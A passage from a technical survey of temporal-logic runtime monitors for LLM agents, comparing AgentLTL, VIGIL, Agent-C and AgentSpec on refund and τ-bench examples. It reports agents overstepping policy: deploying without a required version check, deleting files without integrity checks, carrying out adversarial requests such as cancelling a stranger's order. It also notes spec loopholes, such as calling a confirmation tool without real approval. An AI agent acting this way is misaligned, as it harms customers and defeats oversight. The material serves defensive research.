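The table for O record(x, u) gains a row whenever the agent reads a record. This subformula has no time limit, so the ages make no difference and are left out here:

| Position | Event | Logged in (user, minutes) | Known owners | Orders that violate the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | login(Ana) | (Ana, 0) | none | none |
| 1 | record(B2, Ana) | (Ana, 2) | (B2, Ana) | none |
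| 2 | refund(B2) | (Ana, 5) | (B2, Ana) | none |
| 3 | logout(Ana) | none | (B2, Ana) | none |
| 4 | login(Ben) | (Ben, 0) | (B2, Ana) | none |
| 5 | refund(B2) | (Ben, 1) | (B2, Ana) | **B2** |

Once the tables are up to date, the monitor can treat the rest of the formula as a database query, without going back to the log. The query looks for orders that the agent is refunding now and for which no user appears in both tables. At position 5 it returns B2, so the monitor reports both the violation and the order that caused it.

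The monitor needs memory for its tables, and the table of known owners never shrinks. Basin and colleagues proved that this memory grows at most polynomially with the amount of data seen, provided that all the sets are finite and the clock advances after at most a fixed number of events.

The tables also determine which rule changes the monitor can handle during a run. If the shop shortens its login limit from 30 minutes to 15, the stored ages are enough to apply the new rule. If the shop extends the limit to 60, the monitor cannot recover a login from 40 minutes ago, because it has already deleted the row. Hublet and colleagues study this problem for formulas without variables.

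### Keeping the tables finite

At position 3, ¬logout(u) is true of everyone except Ana. The monitor never lists these people, because it uses the condition only to filter users already in the table, who got there by logging in. The monitor can therefore handle a "since" if finitely many values satisfy its right-hand side and the left-hand side only filters them.

Other formulas need rewriting. Suppose the agent may refund an amount m only if it has read a payment of at least m for the order. A direct translation of the condition is

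O ∃b (paid(x, b) ∧ m ≤ b)

After a payment of $60, this subformula is true of every m up to 60. If amounts can be any real number, the table would have to be infinite. An equivalent formula moves the comparison outside the temporal operator:

∃b (O paid(x, b) ∧ m ≤ b)

The monitor now stores one row, with the order and the $60, and makes the comparison when somebody asks for a refund.

Universal quantifiers need similar care, because a monitor can check only finitely many values. "For every user who is not logged in, the agent refunds none of that user's orders" starts with an infinite set of users. "For every refund of an order with a known owner, that owner is logged in" means the same but starts with a finite set of refunds. The language in *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) requires every universal quantifier to have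 the form ∀x (A → B), where only finitely many values of x may satisfy A. The monitor checks B for each of those values.

Some conditions have finitely many answers only after part of the input is known. Over the natural numbers, x + y ≤ a has infinitely many solutions, but fixing x and a leaves only finitely many values of y. In a temporal formula, the required input may arrive too late. For example, a condition on the past might need an order number that the agent mentions only now, so the monitor could not have built a table for the condition earlier.

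Chowdhury and colleagues' monitor identifies such subformulas in advance, searches the recorded log for them and keeps tables for the rest. Real privacy law requires both methods. One clause of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US financial law, lets a bank disclose a customer's personal information to an unaffiliated company only if it has notified the customer or does so within 30 days. Its formula has seven variables under the outermost quantifier, covering the bank, the company, the customer, the message and its contents. On synthetic logs, the mixed method ran up to 1.5 times as fast as searching alone for this law's rules, and up to 2.5 to 6.5 times as fast for the rules of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

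Basin and colleagues also have a method for infinite sets. A finite automaton that reads the digits of a number can represent the set of all numbers from 60 upwards, and the monitor can combine such automata to compute "and", "not" and "exists", so writers can use negation freely. However, *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) explains that the tool that grew out of this work uses the finite version. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues proved a monitor for the same logic correct in Isabelle/HOL and extracted a working program from the formalisation.

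### Slicing the trace

*Parametric trace slicing*, which Chen and Roşu introduced in 2009, keeps variables out of the formula. A *binding* gives each variable a value, such as x = B2 and u = Ana. The *slice* for a binding contains the events whose data agree with it. An event that mentions only an order belongs to that order's slice for every user. Erasing the data from a slice leaves an ordinary trace of atoms, which a finite automaton can check.

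Without the time limit on logins, the condition on each slice is G(refund → (O record ∧ (¬logout S login))). The six-event log has two slices:

| Binding | Slice | First violation |
|---|---|---|
| x = B2, u = Ana | login, record, refund, logout, refund | second refund |
| x = B2, u = Ben | refund, login, refund | first refund |

If every slice had to pass, Ben's slice would make Ana's proper refund a violation. *Quantified event automata*, which Barringer and colleagues introduced in 2012, avoid this by putting a list of quantifiers in front of the automaton. Here the list is ∀x ∃u, so each order needs at least one user whose slice passes. Ana's slice passes after position 2, so the constraint holds there. After position 5, neither slice passes, which is a violation.

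Ben first appears at position 4, but his slice includes the refund from position 2. A monitor can account for that refund without rereading the log if it also keeps an automaton state for the partial binding x = B2, updated on every event that mentions only the order. When Ben logs in, the monitor copies that state and continues from there.

Putting the quantifiers at the front changes the meaning of some formulas. Moving ∀x outside G is harmless, since "at every moment, for every order" and "for every order, at every moment" mean the same. With ∃u, the order matters, because ∃u G requires the *same* user to satisfy the condition throughout the run. Suppose Ana gives order B2 to Ben, and the agent reads a record naming Ben as the owner just before position 5. The original first-order formula then accepts both refunds, because it can pick Ana for the first and Ben for the second. The sliced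 version rejects the run, because Ana's slice fails at the last refund and Ben's at the first. (If orders can change hands, the first-order formula also needs a correction, because O record(x, u) remembers former owners.)

Reger and Rydeheard (2015) identified fragments of first-order temporal logic that translate into automata on slices. Quantified event automata can also overcome part of the limitation by using variables that a transition may overwrite during the run, such as "the current owner". For a constraint about one ticket, file or order at a time, slicing loses little, and engineers can reuse what they know about ordinary automata.

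### Storing a value for later

The *freeze quantifier* stores a value from the current position and compares it with values at other positions. Henzinger's half-order modal logic (1990) used it for times, and it works equally well for data. If each event has a field *id* containing a ticket number, C3 becomes

G(open → ↓t F(close ∧ id = t))

where ↓t stores the current *id* as t. When the agent opens ticket T9, the rest of the formula waits for a closing of T9.

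Since exactly one value is available to store, ↓t φ is equivalent to both ∃t (t = id ∧ φ) and ∀t (t = id → φ). The monitor never has to search for a value, so the problem of infinite sets does not arise at this step. However, a formula can store only what the current event contains.

This is enough for the ownership half of C2 if orders never change owners. One formula starts at each *record* event, stores the order and its owner, and requires that owner to be logged in at every later refund of the order. A second formula starts at each refund, stores the order, and requires an earlier record of it. Without the second formula, an agent could avoid the rule by refunding an order it never looked up.

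### When new values appear during the run

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) applies first-order temporal logic to LLM agents. Its quantifiers have the form ∀x ∈ D or ∃x ∈ D, where D is a finite list of values that a function extracts from the trace, such as all the files the agent has read. To evaluate ∀x ∈ D φ(x), the program substitutes each value for x and checks the resulting formulas. If D is empty, a ∀ formula is true and an ∃ formula is false.

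On a finished trace this is straightforward. During a run, however, the list can grow. Consider the rule that the agent reads at least one order belonging to Ana:

∃x ∈ D record(x, Ana)

Here D contains the orders read so far. If the agent has read only Ben's order, the formula is false, but reading B2 would make it true. A gate that treated "false so far" as a violation would block an agent that could still comply. With ∀, the mistake would be to treat "true so far" as final, because "every order the agent has read belongs to Ana" can be true for 20 orders and become false at the next.

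A violation of a ∀ rule for one value can be final only if that value stays in the list. For example, if D contains only open tickets, a ticket that broke a rule leaves D when it closes, and the violation disappears from the result. A safer definition of D includes every ticket the agent has ever opened.

Elkoussy and Perez's gate blocks only calls that definitively violate a constraint, and waits until the end of the run to check rules such as "every opened file is eventually closed". Their formal definition is less clear about atoms such as "the agent called *cite*". It evaluates them over the whole trace, which would let a citation made before a search satisfy "every search is followed by a citation". Their worked example uses only the rest of the trace, as the rule requires.

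Basin and colleagues avoid the problem of growing lists by fixing the domain in advance. Their variables range over every possible value, whether or not it appears in the log, and conditions such as refund(x) limit them to the relevant values at each position. But their monitor doesn't check for violations that have become inevitable, and it delays any answer that future data could still change.

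*Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) takes into account how a run could continue, including with new data. Facts about known items stay fixed, but a continuation may introduce new items with facts of their own. In the paper's example, an agent watches a stream of concert tickets and must always bookmark the cheapest so far. It must also end with ticket t123 bookmarked, which costs €100. Once the agent bookmarks a ticket for €90, it can no longer meet both requirements, because later offers can only lower the price of the bookmarked ticket. A monitor that checks only the events so far would not detect this until the session ended. Reasoning about all future data is undecidable in general, so the method works only for restricted classes of formulas.

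### AgentLTL's tests

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 templates, each a procedure such as "process every item in a list, then add up the results". Every template has five levels of difficulty, and the reference solutions contain 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like `tool_a`, so a model cannot guess the procedure from them. Each model made 360 runs in each of three settings:

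- *No gate*: the program scores the finished run.
- *Block and warn*: the gate rejects a violating call with a warning, but lets it through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged.
- *Soft block*: the gate rejects violating calls and ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

The compliance score is the weighted share of constraints that the run satisfies:

| Model | No gate | Block and warn | Soft block | Correct answers, no gate |
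|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% |

Block and warn raised the score of five models and lowered it for two. Soft block gave three models their worst score, probably because a run that ends early leaves required steps undone. Compliance and correctness often diverged. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of the answers right but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls.

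That last figure may overstate how badly the model behaved. The program derives its constraints from a single reference run, so a model that reaches the right answer in a different but sensible order loses points. The reference run also supplies all the concrete values, so the constraints need no quantifiers. The benchmark therefore tests ordering rules and gates, and provides little evidence about the first-order part of the language.

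A separate experiment did use a universal quantifier (∀), in the rule that every identifier, file path and number in an answer must have appeared in some tool's output. Three models answered questions about where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python repositories. Under the default prompt, 49.7% of Qwen3.5-397B's answers and 48.8% of Gemma-4-31B's were correct but broke the rule, and neither model gave a correct answer that obeyed it. Both were apparently answering from memory. When a stricter prompt told them to use only retrieved evidence or refuse, compliance rose, but mostly through refusals, which satisfy the rule trivially because they contain no identifiers to check.

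Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score as a reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 examples from simplified templates. On 39 tasks from two templates left out of training, compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and correct answers from 7.7% to 46.2%. On 39 tasks with unfamiliar tool names, compliance rose from 0.647 to 0.772 and correct answers from 23.1% to 61.5%. On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, while correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. The improvement carried over to new tasks, but it is harder to tell how much of it came from the temporal constraints, because half of the reward was for correct answers and similarity to the reference run.

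### VIGIL's shared variables

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, use a smaller language to enforce the written instructions that accompany agent *skills*, which are packages of tools and documentation. A *pattern* selects events by their action, arguments, output, and success or failure. Six temporal forms then constrain the events that match. Three are the absence, precedence and response patterns that Dwyer and colleagues described. The other three are:

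- *bounded response*: the response must come within a fixed number of events;
- *resolution*: only the latest match has to be resolved by the end of the run;
- *until*: after a trigger, some event is forbidden until another event lifts the ban.

A variable can tie two patterns to the same value. The main example is a program that finds moving objects in dashcam video. It first estimates the camera's own motion, and the rule is that the agent must validate this estimate before using it to align the frames:

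prec(warp ∧ transform = x, validate ∧ target = x)

In the recorded run, the agent validated the final output but never the estimate. The run satisfied a rule that only required some validation before delivery, but it violated the rule with x because no earlier validation had the same estimate as its target.

C2 needs more than one variable on the six-event log, because the refund shares an order with the record, and the record shares a user with the login. If the logging software added the owner's name to each refund, a single variable could link the refund to the login, but a precedence constraint would still ignore logouts.

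VIGIL also takes its vocabulary from the run. Claude Opus 4.6 drafts the rules from the skill's documentation, using only actions, argument names and values that have occurred, and reports any clause it cannot express with them. This creates another version of the growing-domain problem. If the call awaiting approval is the first deletion in the run, the vocabulary must include that call, or there will be no rule about deletions to check it against.

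An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas with data can be true together, then checks the rules against the recorded events. The record is treated as complete, so the solver has no unknown facts to fill in. Its most useful output is the smallest set of conditions that conflict with the record, because this set identifies the call to block.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 152 labelled runs, of which 72 broke a rule in the documentation. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, which check each proposed call, and with Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of the whole run:

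| System | Violating runs detected (of 72) | False alarms (of 80 proper runs) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| LLM judge | 48 | 5 |

Removing argument values from VIGIL's events reduced the share of violations it detected from 95.8% to 63.9%. This is good evidence that rules about real skills depend on data. But the removal disabled simple checks on a single path or setting as well as shared variables, so the drop doesn't measure the contribution of the variables alone. The choice of runs may also have favoured VIGIL, because an LLM had screened many of them for documentation that stated an enforceable rule.

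VIGIL's advantage almost disappeared on two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation. Its F₁ score was 94.2% on AgentDojo, compared with 94.1% for the LLM judge, and 96.3% on SafeAgentBench, compared with 96.0% for AgentSpec.

Li and colleagues also ran 216 tasks with published skills, replacing external commands with stubs that only logged the calls. Of VIGIL's 44 alerts, 34 were real violations. In one, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if the command-line tool was missing or older than version 0.292.0. The agent deployed even though the version check had not confirmed a suitable version.

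In one of the violations VIGIL missed, the agent ran a script that wrote an archive and deleted the original file without the required integrity check in between. The log contained only the call to the script, so there were no separate write and delete events for a variable to connect.

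## How can a formula refer to the state of the system the agent acts on?

The payment half of C2 requires every refund to go to the payment method that paid for the order. Suppose Ana logs in and asks for a refund on order A1, and the agent pays without reading the order's record:

login(Ana), refund(A1, PayPal)

The run is proper if Ana paid through PayPal and violates C2 if she paid by card. Her payment method is in the shop's database, but the log doesn't record it. The log is therefore the same in both cases, so no formula over its events can give the right verdict in both, however expressive the specification language is.

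A monitor can either reconstruct the state from the events, as Basin and colleagues' monitor does with its table of logged-in users, or query the live system when it runs the check. Reconstruction works only if the log contains every change that matters. If an employee changes an order's payment method from the back office, the change won't appear in the agent's log. A query picks up the change but returns only the current value, so the monitor can check a rule about last week's price only if someone stored that price. The verdict is also reliable only if the code that answers the query is correct and nobody changes the database between the query and the agent's call.

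The shop could instead require the agent to read the order's record before any refund. The log would then contain the payment method, and a first-order formula could compare it with the refund. But C2 doesn't require this lookup, and the logged record may be out of date by the time the agent issues the refund.

With a query, the formula is simple:

G ∀x ∀m (refund(x, m) → paidBy(x) = m)

Here paidBy(x) is the payment method recorded for order x at that moment. The formula needs no temporal operator except G, because the database already stores the relevant history.

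### Variables and actions

A state-based specification lists variables and describes how each step may change them, whereas an event-based one constrains which events may follow which. Lamport's temporal logic of actions (TLA) is state-based. *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991) keeps only Pnueli's original operator "forever" (G) and generalises statements about one state to *actions*, which are statements about a pair of states. In an action, a plain variable stands for the old value and a primed variable for the new one.

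The action x′ = x + 1 is true of any step that raises x by 1. In introducing the 1994 journal version of *The Temporal Logic of Actions*, Lamport compares this action with the assignment x := x + 1 in a program. The action constrains only x, so another variable y may change in the same step. A specification therefore has to state which variables stay the same.

A small specification of the refund agent needs two variables. *User* is the person logged in, or "none", and *refund* is a table that maps each order to the payment method that received its refund, or to "none". Two other tables, *owner* and *paidBy*, never change.

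- Init: user = none ∧ ∀x (refund[x] = none)
- Login(u): user = none ∧ user′ = u ∧ refund′ = refund
- Logout: user ≠ none ∧ user′ = none ∧ refund′ = refund
- Refund(x, m): owner[x] = user ∧ paidBy[x] = m ∧ user′ = user ∧ refund′ = (refund, with x set to m)
- Next: ∃u Login(u) ∨ Logout ∨ ∃x ∃m Refund(x, m)

The whole specification is then a single formula of a standard shape, "initial condition and always next-step":

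Init ∧ G [Next]_v

where v stands for the pair (user, refund), and [Next]_v means Next ∨ v′ = v. Every step must therefore be a login, a logout, a refund, or a step that leaves both variables unchanged. The first two conditions of Refund are the two halves of C2.

One can now prove that every refund on record went to the right place:

G ∀x (refund[x] = none ∨ refund[x] = paidBy[x])

The part inside the G is true at the start, when the table contains only "none". No step can make it false, because logins, logouts and steps that change nothing don't alter the table, and Refund writes only a method equal to paidBy[x]. The proof uses temporal reasoning only for one induction along the run, and the rest is ordinary reasoning about pairs of states.

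The specification is a safety property. To demand progress, a TLA specification adds fairness conditions.

### Steps that change nothing

The v′ = v alternative lets descriptions at different levels of detail satisfy the same formula. A real refund might take three steps: the software locks the order's record, contacts the bank and writes the result. Only the third step changes *refund*, so in the specification the first two just repeat the same state, which v′ = v allows. Adding or removing repeated states doesn't change the value of a TLA formula, but it can change the value of an LTL formula with X. For example, "the state after a request shows the refund" is true of the one-step description and false of the three-step one. Merz writes in *A More Complete TLA* that this shortcoming led Lamport to TLA, since LTL's global "next state" prevents specifiers from relating descriptions at different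 levels.

However, ignoring repeated states can hide a repeated action. Suppose the agent refunds A1 to Ana's card twice. The second payment writes the same method into the same place in the table, so neither variable changes, and in the specification the step is indistinguishable from one in which nothing happened. Adding refund[x] = none to the conditions of Refund doesn't help, because the formula allows unchanged steps anyway. An event-based formula could detect the second refund, because the log contains both.

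The state-based remedy is a variable that every refund changes, such as total[x], the amount refunded so far on order x. A refund of a dollars on order x requires a > 0 and total[x] + a ≤ price[x], and sets total′[x] = total[x] + a. This also permits partial refunds, such as for one lamp out of two, as long as they total no more than the price.

### Hidden variables

A specification can also mention a variable that the real system doesn't have. The formula ∃b φ is true of a trace if φ can be made true by adding an atom b to the trace and choosing "true" or "false" for it separately at each position. Logicians call b a *flexible* variable because its value can change with time, whereas the u in the ownership half of C2 stands for one user.

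One hidden bit is enough for the constraint that defeated LTL, that p holds at every even position:

∃b (b ∧ G(b ↔ X ¬b) ∧ G(b → p))

The first two parts make b true at position 0 and flip it at every step, so b is true exactly at the even positions. The third part requires p there. In the run where the planner makes only read-only calls and the executor reads at position 1 and writes at position 3, the values are:

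| Position | Agent | p (read-only call) | b | b → p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | planner | true | true | true |
| 1 | executor | true | false | true |
| 2 | planner | true | true | true |
| 3 | executor | false | false | true |
| 4 | planner | true | true | true |

The run satisfies the formula, as it should. On a finite trace, the middle part has to be G(b → X̃ ¬b) ∧ G(¬b → X̃ b), where X̃ is weak next. A monitor can track b with one bit of memory.

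The same method works for any Büchi automaton, deterministic or not. The specifier adds one hidden atom for each state of the automaton. The formula requires that exactly one of these atoms is true at each position, that the first state is an initial state, that each step follows a transition, and that an accepting state occurs infinitely often. LTL with hidden atoms can therefore express all *ω-regular* properties, which are the properties that Büchi automata can define.

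Linear temporal logic with quantifiers over atoms can express only ω-regular properties. Given an automaton for φ that reads b along with the other atoms, erasing b from its transitions gives an automaton for ∃b φ, which chooses the value of b nondeterministically at each step. Negation also preserves ω-regularity, because the complement of an ω-regular property is ω-regular, as Büchi proved in the 1960s.

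TLA has hidden variables too, but its version of ∃ also ignores repeated states. TLA therefore cannot express the even-position constraint, because repeating one state moves every later state from an even position to an odd one or the reverse. Merz defined a more general form of the logic, proved that it also ignores repeated states, and showed that standard TLA is equally expressive once hidden propositions are available. This limitation matters little for the planner and the executor, because their constraint depends on whose turn it is, and a variable *turn* that changes when control passes from one agent to the other can represent that directly.

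### Comparing a value with an earlier one

"The total is at most $42" concerns a single moment, so a counter outside the logic can handle it. "The total never falls" compares two moments, so the monitor must also store the total from the previous event. Storing it is easy, but detecting when a violation has become inevitable is hard.

Suppose that the total may never fall and must be at most $42 when the session ends. After a refund of $50, the agent can no longer comply. But a monitor that treats "the total did not fall" and "the total is at most $42" as unrelated atoms will report only "violated so far", because without arithmetic it cannot rule out a later position where both are true.

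Gianola and colleagues built a monitor for a language that extends LTLf with data and an operator ◁ for a variable's previous value. In TLA, the old value is b and the new one is b′, whereas here the old value is ◁b and the new one is b, so a monitor has both values as soon as an event arrives. The first position has no previous value, and any comparison that uses ◁ is false there.

In their ticket example, t is the ticket on offer, b is the bookmarked ticket, and *myc* is the concert that the buyer wants to attend. One rule makes the agent switch to a cheaper ticket:

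con(t) = myc ∧ (◁b = undef ∨ price(t) < price(◁b)) → b = t

The second rule requires b = ◁b if the offer is for a different concert or costs more than the bookmark. Neither rule covers an offer for the right concert at the same price. The paper assumes that the agent then keeps its bookmark, but the formula as printed allows it to bookmark anything. If the bookmark costs €90 and another €90 ticket arrives, the agent may switch to ticket t123 at €100. The conclusion that the agent can never return to t123 therefore holds only if the second rule uses ≥ instead of >.

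No algorithm can always determine whether a run can still satisfy a formula with arithmetic. Two number variables are enough to simulate any computer program, even if each step can only add 1 to a variable, subtract 1 from it or test whether it is zero. A formula can describe such a simulation and require it to halt, so a monitor that could always determine whether the formula can still be satisfied would solve the halting problem.

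Gianola and colleagues therefore leave out quantifiers. Their monitor always works for certain classes of formulas that combine linear arithmetic with lookups in a read-only database. An automaton handles the order of events, and an SMT solver handles the data. So far they have a prototype and a preliminary evaluation. In this scheme, the shop's paidBy can be a lookup only if an order's payment method never changes. Otherwise it has to be a variable with a value at each position.

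### Agent-C's language

Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C combines events with live queries. Its language has five predicates, which can be joined with "and", "or" and "not". In the table, P and Q are tools, t and t′ are positions in the trace, and φ and ψ are conditions on the data of the calls.

| Predicate | Translation to first-order logic |
|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ) | ∀t (P at t → φ) |
| Exists(P, φ) | ∃t (P at t ∧ φ) |
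| Before(P, φ, Q, ψ) | ∀t (P at t ∧ φ → ∃t′ < t (Q at t′ ∧ ψ)) |
| After(P, φ, Q, ψ) | ∀t (P at t ∧ φ → ∃t′ > t (Q at t′ ∧ ψ)) |
| Seq(P, φ, Q, ψ) | ∃t ∃t′ > t (P at t ∧ φ ∧ Q at t′ ∧ ψ) |

Before requires an earlier call to Q only if the agent calls P, while Seq requires both calls to happen. In Before, ψ can refer to the output of the earlier call, so a rule can require that a login succeeded and returned the user who owns the order.

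The construct *state()* provides the queries. The tools' developers write *projection functions*, which read the database without changing it. For the payment half of C2, the condition on a return is:

state(payment_method_same(order, payment)) = true ∨ contains(payment, "gift_card")

Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation of the policy, which requires a gift card to be in the user's account already. But the second part checks only that the payment method's identifier contains "gift_card", so somebody else's gift card would pass unless the refund tool itself rejects it.

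The language has no "since", so without a query it cannot express C1. Consider two runs with a single user:

- login, access, logout, login, access, logout
- login, access, logout, access, login, access, logout

The first run satisfies C1. The second violates it, because the agent reads the account between a logout and the next login. If repeated calls carry the same data, the value of every predicate depends only on the order of the first and last calls to each tool. That order is the same in both runs, so no combination of predicates can distinguish them. A projection function that returns whether the user is logged in would solve the problem. The problem did not arise in the tests, because τ-bench has no logout tool.

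### The solver check

Each time the model proposes a call, Agent-C goes through four steps:

1. It checks that the arguments have the right types.
2. It runs the projection functions that the specification needs for this tool.
3. It adds the call and the values from the database to the trace, and translates the trace into first-order logic.
4. It asks Z3, an SMT solver, whether the trace and the specification can be true together, given that the run must end at some point.

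If Z3 returns yes, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call, including when Z3 finds no answer within its two-minute limit.

The check tests whether there is at least one acceptable way to finish the run. It covers all the rules at once, so it can catch conflicts between them, which ContrAgent's separate checks can miss.

When the model tries to end the session, the solver checks whether the run may stop there. If an After rule's second call hasn't happened, the session ends in an error state. The theorem that every execution complies covers only sessions that end without this error. Agent-C can therefore detect an unclosed file, but it can't make the agent close it.

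After a rejection, the model has to propose something else. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to the tool's name and generate the call again from there. With models behind a commercial interface, it has to send the whole prompt again. Qwen3-8B reached 100% conformance with both methods, but it completed more tasks when Agent-C went back to the tool's name than when it sent the prompt again (42.1% versus 36.5% in the retail domain and 39.3% versus 36.7% in the airline domain).

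### How well Agent-C performed

The tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. *Conformance* is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the specified policies. *Utility* is the share in which it followed them and completed the task. With Agent-C, conformance was 100% for every model in both domains.

| Model | Retail conformance, no gate | Retail utility, no gate → Agent-C | Airline conformance, no gate | Airline utility, no gate → Agent-C |
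|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 11.3% → 42.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% | 17.5% → 52.8% | 30.7% | 14.7% → 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 35.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 71.3% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The Qwen models' gains in utility come partly from how utility is defined. A task completed while breaking a rule counts as zero, so Qwen3-8B could not have scored above 23.5% in retail without a gate, however many tasks it finished. The gains for the two stronger models are small but consistent. Average utility, weighted by number of tasks, rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. These averages are from the ICLR 2026 abstract by Kamath and colleagues. Another version of the abstract has higher figures, which don't match the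 results for individual domains.

The evaluation also included 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a stranger's order. Without a gate, Sonnet 4.5 conformed in 23.5% of the retail attacks and carried out the harmful request in 29.4%, while GPT-5 conformed in 70.6% and carried out the request in 3.9%. With Agent-C, neither model carried out any harmful requests. GPT-5's overall lead in conformance (83.7% to 77.4%) came entirely from these attacks, since both models averaged about 86% on the ordinary tasks.

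A conformance score of 100% means that the runs satisfied the specification as written. If the specification allows refunds to a stranger's gift card, such a refund counts as conforming. Some policies also require the customer to confirm an action, but a "yes" in the chat is not a tool call, so the agent records the approval by calling an added tool, `action_confirmed`. An agent that misread the conversation could call this tool without any approval, and the specification would still allow the next step.

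Kamath and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 write the retail specifications from the policy text. With these, Qwen3-8B reached 100% conformance and 42.1% utility, the same as with the handwritten ones. The paper calls both versions correct, but the printed examples for `get_user_details`, which reads a customer's profile, differ in a way that the equal benchmark scores did not reveal. The handwritten rule requires the profile to belong to the user whom the agent has just identified. The generated rule requires only that some lookup by email succeeded, so the agent could read Ben's profile for a customer who has identified herself as Ana.

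### Trigger, predicate and response

AgentSpec, which served as a baseline in these tests, has a simpler language. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, build each rule from three parts:

- a *trigger*, such as a proposed action, a change of state or the end of the task;
- a *check*, which is a list of predicates that must all be true;
- an *enforcement*, which can stop the agent, ask the user, make the LLM examine its own plan, or carry out a predefined action.

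In their main example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. The payment half of C2 has the same structure. Its trigger is a refund, its check is that the refund method differs from the original payment method, and its enforcement is to stop.

The grammar has no temporal operators and no variables that link two calls. A rule for C1 therefore needs a predicate such as "nobody is logged in", implemented in ordinary code. The language offers more responses than Agent-C, which can only refuse a call and ask for another. But it does not help ensure that the code tracks the history correctly, and no solver can check whether the rules leave the agent a way to finish.

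This is often enough for hazards visible in a single action. AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by code agents and eliminated all hazardous actions in the household tasks. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for the household agents, 95.6% of the alarms were correct, but the rules caught only 71.0% of the risks.

On τ-bench's ordinary tasks, AgentSpec raised the Qwen models' conformance to 84–86% in the retail domain and 65–79% in the airline domain. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec's airline utility was 38.7%, slightly better than Agent-C's 35.8%. In one adversarial case, an agent guarded by AgentSpec identified the customer correctly and then tried to read someone else's order.

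Kamath and colleagues attribute such failures to AgentSpec's inability to express properties of the tools' state. The grammar alone doesn't show whether AgentSpec has this limitation, because its predicates are domain-specific code and could presumably query the database for the order's owner. The AgentSpec scores therefore also depend on which predicates the researchers wrote.

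## How much does checking cost?

Agent-C discards a proposed call if its solver finds no answer within two minutes, so a slow check can block a legitimate refund. How much computation a check needs depends on the logic and on the task, which may be model checking, checking a finished trace, monitoring, or testing *satisfiability* (whether a formula can be true at all). The author of a rule manual can use a satisfiability test to find out whether the rules contradict each other. *Model checking* (2019) lists this sanity check among the uses of satisfiability.

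Complexity classes group problems by how much time or memory solving them takes in the worst case as the input gets longer. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

- *P*: the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the input's length, such as n². Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986) showed that CTL model checking is in P, and Alur and colleagues showed the same for ATL.
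- *NP*: every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. *Co-NP* is the counterpart for "no". Emerson, Jutla and Sistla (1993) showed that mu-calculus model checking is in both.
- *PSPACE*: the memory is polynomial, but the running time may be exponential. Sistla and Clarke (1985) proved that satisfiability and model checking are PSPACE-complete for LTL, with or without past operators. De Giacomo and Vardi proved it for LTLf satisfiability, and Emerson and Lei (1985) for CTL\* model checking.
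- *EXPTIME* and *EXPSPACE*: the time or the memory, respectively, is exponential. Satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete for CTL, by results of Fischer and Ladner (1979) and of Emerson and Halpern, for the mu-calculus (Emerson and Jutla, 1988) and for ATL (Walther and colleagues, 2006).
- *2EXPTIME*: the time is doubly exponential, roughly 2^(2ⁿ). Vardi and Stockmeyer (1985) and Emerson and Jutla placed CTL\* satisfiability here. Schewe (2008) did so for ATL\* satisfiability, and Alur and colleagues for ATL\* model checking.
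- *Undecidable*: no program can answer every instance.

Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, but every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case.

Markey and Schnoebelen (2003) studied finished traces, and Havelund and Roşu (2002) gave an algorithm for monitoring past-time formulas. Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed that LTLf model checking is PSPACE-complete for systems whose runs end. Szałas (1986) showed that validity in first-order temporal logic has no complete proof procedure, and Vardi (1982) showed that evaluating a first-order query on a finite database is PSPACE-complete.

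| Logic | Satisfiability | Model checking | Finished trace | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete: Sistla and Clarke | PSPACE-complete: Sistla and Clarke | Polynomial time: Markey and Schnoebelen | PSPACE-complete per verdict: follows from satisfiability |
| Past-time LTL | PSPACE-complete: Sistla and Clarke | PSPACE-complete: Sistla and Clarke | Polynomial time: Markey and Schnoebelen | Linear time per event, without look-ahead: Havelund and Roşu |
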